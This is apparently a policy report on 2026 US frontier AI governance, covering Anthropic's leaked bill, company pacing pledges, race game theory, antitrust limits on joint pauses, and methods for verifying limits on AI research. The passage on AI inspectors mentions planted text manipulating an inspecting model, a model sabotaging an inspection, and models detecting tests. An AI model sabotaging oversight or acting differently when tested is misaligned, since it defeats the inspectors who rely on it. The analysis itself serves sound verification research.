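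Anthropic has tried to shape this legislation too. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The leaked bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

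This last condition would be especially hard to meet for a research loop, because most of the evidence would be inside the company and the danger might come from a model two generations later. Under a licence, by contrast, the company would have to show that its work was safe.

The leak also gives some idea of Anthropic's influence. After the criticism, the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The main proposals now leave stronger state laws alone, so on this point Anthropic has not got what it asked for in the draft. That is only mildly reassuring, because the public saw this draft by accident and may never see others.

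Democrats won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate in the November midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if every member votes. Any law that Trump opposed would therefore need many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more states, and Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in the spring.

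### Capture, competence and companies that leave

All three main bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already is. IFP considers this an advantage because the department also has experts on chips, exports and the AI industry. But the department also promotes American business, and a similar conflict of interest weakened Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. An independent agency would take longer to set up, so Congress might reasonably start with CAISI, as long as the people who judge risks don't report to the officials who promote exports.

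A legal power to review models may achieve little without enough expert staff. The American AI Security Act would let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency could approve models by failing to finish its reviews. Without that rule, a slow agency could hold up a model indefinitely. More money for CAISI would reduce both risks, and is one of the few measures that would be useful even if automated research proved less dangerous than many people fear.

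Critics of national regulation also worry that companies will move. Leaving a single state is fairly easy, and New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly there. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a frontier developer would have to move thousands of specialists and find enough chips and electricity elsewhere. The government used export controls in June to cut off foreign users, and it could also use them to stop chips or model weights from leaving the country. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to do business there, as the EU does.

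Competitors already abroad are a more serious difficulty. IFP thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today just by threatening legal action, but that acting alone might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese developers. The disadvantage would be small for reports and audits, which cost little compared with a training run, but much larger for a limit on the research itself.

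## Why can rival companies not simply agree to slow down?

A company or country that holds back alone helps its rivals, so the leading companies might do better to agree on a limit. Several have said they want something like this, but they have not made an agreement, partly because each company could gain by breaking it and partly because making it could be illegal.

### What the companies have offered

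Anthropic made the first conditional offer in June 2026, writing in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Expecting to do so is weaker than promising to, and the offer depends on a way to check that everyone has stopped, which does not exist yet. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would do little except change who leads.

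On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of rival companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might improve AI faster than people could learn to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that the signatories do not want a pause.

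The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google on the first evening. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Most staff had not signed, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was absent.

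On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman backed him the same day, as did Musk, who wrote only "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

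Anthropic's position has become less clear since June, when it offered to pause if others did. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

### The race as a game

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The following example uses invented numbers for two companies, where higher is better. Each row shows what a company gets from its own choice.

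| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

This result depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. The winner of the race is also exposed to the dangers of what it builds. If that danger reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, a company does better to slow when its rival slows, because 3 is more than 2, but it still does better to race when its rival races. Either outcome is then stable, and each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to slow. If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth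 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Trust is not enough in the original game, because a company that is certain its rival will slow down still gains most by cheating. A penalty can change that. If a company that gets caught ends up with 0, and the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − d) on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is the better choice when d is above 25%. But a company that gets caught may keep much of what it has learned. If it ended up with 2 instead of 0, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50%. Inspectors would therefore need to catch cheating reliably, and early enough to limit what the company gains from it.

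It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Companies in either game would behave that way. The difference matters because companies in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance, which is easier to provide than punishment.

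### What the game leaves out

In March a White House official counted at least five frontier labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Suppose there are five, and one will slow down only if there is at least an even chance that all four rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to be about 84% confident that each of them will slow down, since 0.84⁴ is roughly one half. Each Chinese developer added to the agreement would raise the confidence required.

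Some companies are also further ahead than others. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, so a company in fourth place might value the agreement at 2 instead of 3. Even with the harshest penalty, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 50% to deter that company from cheating. A common ceiling on capability would appeal more to companies that are behind, because they could keep working until they reached it, but the leader would lose its advantage. Negotiators would have to choose between these two kinds of limit or find a compromise. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short period of undetected cheating could change their order.

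The companies in the example choose once, but real companies would choose repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier. With the example's payoffs, a company that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by racing from then on. Restraint can then hold without any outside penalty, provided the chance of another round is always above one third.

A research loop makes the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent to cheating. If a few months of cheating gave a company automated researchers that kept extending its lead, its rivals might never be able to retaliate. An agreement would probably be easiest to keep now, while cheating brings only a modest advantage, and hardest to keep when AI research is close to fully automated.

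The companies may also disagree about the danger. If one believes that racing alone is worth 2 and its rival believes it is worth 4, the first must expect the second to cheat, so it races too. Felstead adds that each developer might think it is more careful than the others and should therefore continue. Governments disagree too. Asked about Amodei's warning, President Trump said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

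### Why a promise to slow down could be illegal

Even companies that trusted one another would face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as one.

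Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering, and the Court called this "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. A judge might be more sympathetic if the product could cause a catastrophe for people who had never bought it, but no court has ruled on such a case.

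The risk depends on how companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notify the other developers. They would then stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the model met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

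Felstead considers several versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the companies have made no agreement. A formal contract between them carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, are easier to defend but still risky. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made a deal.

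A company can lawfully watch a rival slow down and choose to do the same. Publicly announcing the terms on which it would slow down is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to set out how the company would price its services if its only rival stopped competing for its customers. Anthropic's offer is much vaguer and concerns safety instead of prices, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about a statement like "we would if others did".

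Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue as well, and a company that loases may have to pay three times the damage. A lawsuit followed Amodei's September essay within nine days. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that they agreed to anything, but defending such a case is expensive.

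European law is at least as direct, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would also restrict technical development, although it would be meant to protect people, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that would have benefited the public.

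An agreement can escape the European ban if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. A short pause tied to one dangerous capability would have a better chance than a general limit on the speed of research.

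### What rivals can share, and what might change

American developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. Members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Forum does not inspect or grade them the way INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants.

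The Forum is cautious even about subjects its members have a common interest in, such as distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using it to copy their work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies this careful about distillation are unlikely to discuss how fast each should train its next model.

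Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one and says OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The two men may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or their release dates.

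Existing antitrust exemptions do not help much. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the law protecting joint research ventures would shield companies only partly. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but the answer often takes months and does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

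Some respondents to the inquiry proposed safe harbours, conditions under which the agencies would not object. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants one for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, suggests one for research collaborations with up to 25% of the market. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would presumably exceed that share, and it would achieve little without most of them.

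A bill introduced in July by two Republicans and two Democrats would go further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that jointly delay developing or releasing AI to address listed dangers, including AI that improves itself in ways that seriously reduce human oversight. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. A court could still stop them, and an American law would not protect them from European fines. The Just Security article, whose authors' institute helped shape the bill, supports it.

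Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement, but Congress would have to choose the thresholds.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Many antitrust specialists distrust AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies had made the request to both Congress and regulators by October, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep out newcomers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.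 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Most of the specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The leading AI companies also share some owners and partners. For example, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and competes with it.

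The timing of Anthropic's share offering added to the suspicion. The company had already confidentially filed draft papers when Amodei published his September essay, and it was reportedly aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that public investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility", which the essay reinforced. A slower race could also lower investors' expectations and reduce computing costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. This connection is indirect, and METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but a government-appointed evaluator would not raise the same doubt.

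There is also evidence that the companies are willing to make sacrifices. Besides its six-week training delay, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. If it trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of each cycle, though staff could keep using the previous model during it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported both measures on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them. Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering, citing safety.

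Amodei now also says that federal law should leave states free to pass stricter rules and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably not ask for this. But Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators all the access the companies promised.

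The companies' leaders can sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that suit them, so it is better to judge a proposal by its details than by their motives. Requiring every developer to get an expensive licence would hurt newcomers most, while limiting only the largest research programmes would mainly affect the companies asking for the limit. The most convincing offer would be a common ceiling that let rivals catch up. Anthropic has not gone that far. It has offered to pause only if the companies close behind it stop too.

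## How could a limit on AI research be verified?

Anthropic has offered to pause if its rivals do too, but that depends on a way to confirm that they have stopped. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips, because the alternatives are harder to track. Model weights fit on a small drive, and electricity has so many uses that a large power bill is weak evidence of AI work.

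Inspectors would have to establish that declared chips are where their owner says, that no large undeclared sites exist, and that declared chips do only what the agreement permits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the last task into checking that the operator's account of what the chips did is true, that the activities in it comply with the rules, and that no large block of chip time is missing from it. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, as Iraq did when it hid nuclear work at undeclared sites.

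### Finding the chips

The simplest tool is a chip registry. Manufacturers record who buys each AI chip, owners report any resale or move, and inspectors visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras. The inspections require only existing technology and permission to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain has few companies and developers are learning to spread a training run over several smaller sites, which are harder to find.

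A registry would fail if smugglers diverted new chips or if inspectors could not trace those already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, nearly 40,000 chips would be missing, and a few thousand are enough for what the paper counts as large-scale work.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. IFP supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks to prevent smuggling. The weak point is the secret digital key that a chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer in the chip's place.

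Satellites can spot large building sites, and infrared images can show the heat a data centre gives off. Governments already have these tools, but a developer could build underground or underwater, or divide its chips among ordinary-looking buildings. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement. Hiding a site also creates risks for the developer. Few contractors have experience with underwater data centres, for example, and their staff might reveal the project.

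Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to have the best chance of finding them.

### Counting the work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with what the operator declares. This is compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they achieve 40% of that maximum on average. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

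100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the operator declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and another 0.8 × 10^26 for serving customers, about a tenth of the chips' total computation is unaccounted for. That is as much as 10,000 of the chips would do in the same 90 days, so the operator would have to explain the gap.

The result depends heavily on the 40% figure, which engineers call utilisation. If the chips ran at 44%, the operator could hide another 3 × 10^25 operations without leaving a gap in the accounts. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with measurement errors at plutonium plants. Sensors can reduce the error, but Baker and colleagues expect this kind of accounting to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

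### Metering inside data centres

A power meter can also give some idea of what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model, they calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use has no such steady rhythm during inference (running a trained model), because the mix of requests keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. Their method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of the eight ways they tried to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small tests, hiding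 training this way also required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

These results are promising, but they come from simulated data, and other work with a regular rhythm can trigger false alarms. Tests on real chips have so far used sensors much closer to the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

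*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses measurements that chips already make of themselves. Kimpson and colleagues report that this approach identified training 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time on disguised versions of the hardest workloads. An operator might also falsify the measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to prevent this does not exist yet.

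Outside meters are easier to protect, and operators could add them to existing buildings. But precise accounting might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### Security features in the chips themselves

Features built into a chip could give inspectors the most detailed view of its work. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, could ensure that the chip keeps a signed record of every model it runs and the data it uses. Confidential Computing, a related feature of some current chips, lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Manufacturers might eventually build chips that stop working when an operator breaks the rules.

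Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module in Intel hardware that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips from an American designer.

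### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's chips by recording the data that passes between the chips and repeating some of the work elsewhere. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) proposes a detailed design that uses network taps, which are small devices on the data centre's cables. The taps turn the passing data into short digital fingerprints and send only those to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data.

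Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute less incriminating data, because the fingerprints would not match. Computers in a sealed facility then repeat the calculation with the declared model and release only a result in an agreed format. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how taps could cover every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

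Inspectors need to repeat very little of the work. If 1% of work units break the rules, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). That chance is almost the same whether the data centre processed a million units or a billion. In the simple race between two companies, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 25%, or 50% if the cheater kept part of its gains. At the same 1% violation rate, 29 checks would be enough to pass the first threshold and 69 the second.

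Rarer violations take more checks to find. If only one unit in 1,000 breaks the rules, 300 checks will find a violation 26% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. These odds hold only if the record is complete and inspectors recognise a violation when they re-run it. An operator might prepare data that passes a partial re-run even though the chips did something else. Taps are little use if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. The most thorough monitoring would cover the links between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the network hardware.

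False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A software error or a cosmic ray that flips one bit can produce a mismatch. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but excusing every mismatch would let a real cheater blame a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

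Cankaya's system, which nobody has yet built at full size, is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the upper limit would be $300 million and the ideal would be under $30 million.

Faster detection may not always help. In a theoretical paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, faster detection can tempt each of two rivals to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

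### Inspecting without learning secrets

Any inspection could also be an opportunity for theft. The evidence that a company is keeping an agreement includes its code, training data and model weights, which a rival would most like to have. Monitoring devices could contain hidden transmitters. To guard against this, both sides could agree on simple, open designs, scan the finished devices, and physically limit how much information leaves the building. If inspectors receive only a yes or no from each check, 1,000 checks can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

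The main attraction of AI inspectors is that they could limit what an inspection reveals. A model that both sides trusted could read a company's records inside a sealed computer and report only whether the company had broken the agreement. Technicians could then erase the model's memory, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

But the company could plant text in its records to manipulate the model, and IFP expects a constant contest between new tricks and new defences. Scher adds that inspectors would have to confirm that the model had examined the right code every time and was not sabotaging the inspection. AI tools that review code are already common, but they look for bugs and security holes and were not designed for cases where the code's owner is trying to deceive them.

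Human inspectors are available now and can follow up on anything unexpected. Scher suggests placing auditors full-time at the leading developers and giving international inspectors the right to search other sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member state demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. Escorts and a fixed list of questions can limit what inspectors learn, but they also make it easier to hide things from the inspectors.

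Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore verify some limits very soon if they were willing to let a rival's experts into their most valuable data centres. IFP thinks an international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. Better technology would mainly reduce how much each side had to reveal or switch off.

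### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that sensors would miss, such as a secret site or a plan to tamper with the sensors. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 200 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87%. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%.

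Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Interviews with staff can also expose a lie. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and nobody knows how often such a team would stay silent.

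Automated research would make these small teams more capable. If 20 people and a large number of AI agents can do the work of 1,000 researchers, far fewer people could report a violation. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training the agents to report violations. A cheater would try to remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers themselves.

### Why research loops are harder to check

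Researchers developed many of these methods to detect large training runs, but much of the work in a research loop is inference. A trained model doing research reads and writes text, as it does when serving customers. A power meter cannot show whether the model is designing an experiment or helping a customer with a spreadsheet.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising way to prevent training has the same gap. They would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128 and let each chip exchange data quickly within its group but only slowly with the outside world. The groups could not efficiently join a large training run, but they could still serve text to customers and run AI systems that do research.

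To catch forbidden research, inspectors would have to examine what the models read and write. Scher proposes software that scans this text automatically, but users or models could disguise their work. The scan would also have to cover almost every relevant chip. Based on Chan and colleagues' estimate of how much work expert-level models could do on OpenAI's compute, a hidden 1% of that compute could do 200,000 researcher-days of work every day.

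Useful experiments can also be very small. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods needed less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or around 10^21 operations in total. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a 1% error would hide about 3,000 experiments of that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

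However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a developer has to test the best ones at a larger scale, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

Better algorithms make the problem worse over time. IFP reports that the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 3 × 10^25 a year from now. An operator could then hide the whole training run in the gap between 40% and 44% utilisation. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better training data would also let AI keep improving under a cap on compute.

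Growth in the number of chips also shortens the time available to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause at the frontier while their compute keeps growing. Each month, a secret project would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring could be very valuable. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely, and suggest using the time to prepare defences.

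### Which limits inspectors could check

Limits on large, visible activities are the easiest to check, and limits on what researchers may think about are the hardest.

| Limit | Could inspectors check it? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Probably, at declared sites | Hidden or widely scattered chips |
| Declared chips run only approved models | Possibly, once taps and re-running are reliable | Using an approved model for forbidden research |
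| No AI research by AI models | Only by scanning text on nearly all relevant chips | Disguised requests or a small hidden site |
| No small experiments | Not with monitoring hardware alone | A few unregistered chips |
| Only training that makes AI safer | Perhaps never | Claiming a safety purpose for other work |

A company could evade a limit on the share of compute it uses for research by labeling its AI researchers' work as customer service. Inspectors would again have to read the text to detect this.

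Inspectors may still be able to make secret research less useful. Scher suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A developer might discover a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but using it in a large declared data centre would risk exposure. Such a review is probably the best available answer to the problem of small experiments, though it would fail if the developer also had a large hidden site.

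Testing finished models for unexplained improvements could provide another warning. But developers would have to hand over the models, and the models may detect that they are being tested. A surprising score would also only be a reason to investigate further.

All these checks would be easier before AI systems can do research without people. Secret research currently needs both chips and rare human experts, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. Once models can replace those experts, secret research will need only chips and a copy of the weights.

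### How ready the field is

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that figure optimistic. Funding has been small too. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, one of the leading approaches.

Some prototypes now exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a summer 2026 paper from the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, so the published failures will be especially useful evidence.

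IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a verification consortium that would direct research and share equipment. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, which few university groups can afford. The consortium would provide test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and later build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. IFP also wants the Pentagon's research agency to fund prototypes, as it did for detecting nuclear tests under Project Vela.

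The consortium would also run a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others and try to break them without getting caught. Teams could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much better test than a demonstration in which nobody tries to cheat. IFP concedes, however, that the contestants could not match a major government's best hackers and that foreign governments might distrust technology developed with American involvement.

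*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides could check. But leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that they could fully automate AI research by 2028. Any agreement made before the new hardware is ready would have to rely mostly on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

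## What have the United States, China and other states agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI, and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI research. Officials have also described wider understandings, but usually only one of the two governments has mentioned them.

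### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI near San Francisco in November 2023 and authorised a meeting of officials, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive", according to SecurityWeek. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

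Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. They said the Americans brought a large delegation and wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese officials treated that danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

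MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both countries to send senior officials together with real technical experts next time, so that the talks do not stall as they did in Geneva. Better delegations would help if the two sides misunderstood each other there, but would do little if China came mainly to talk about chips, as the American officials remember.

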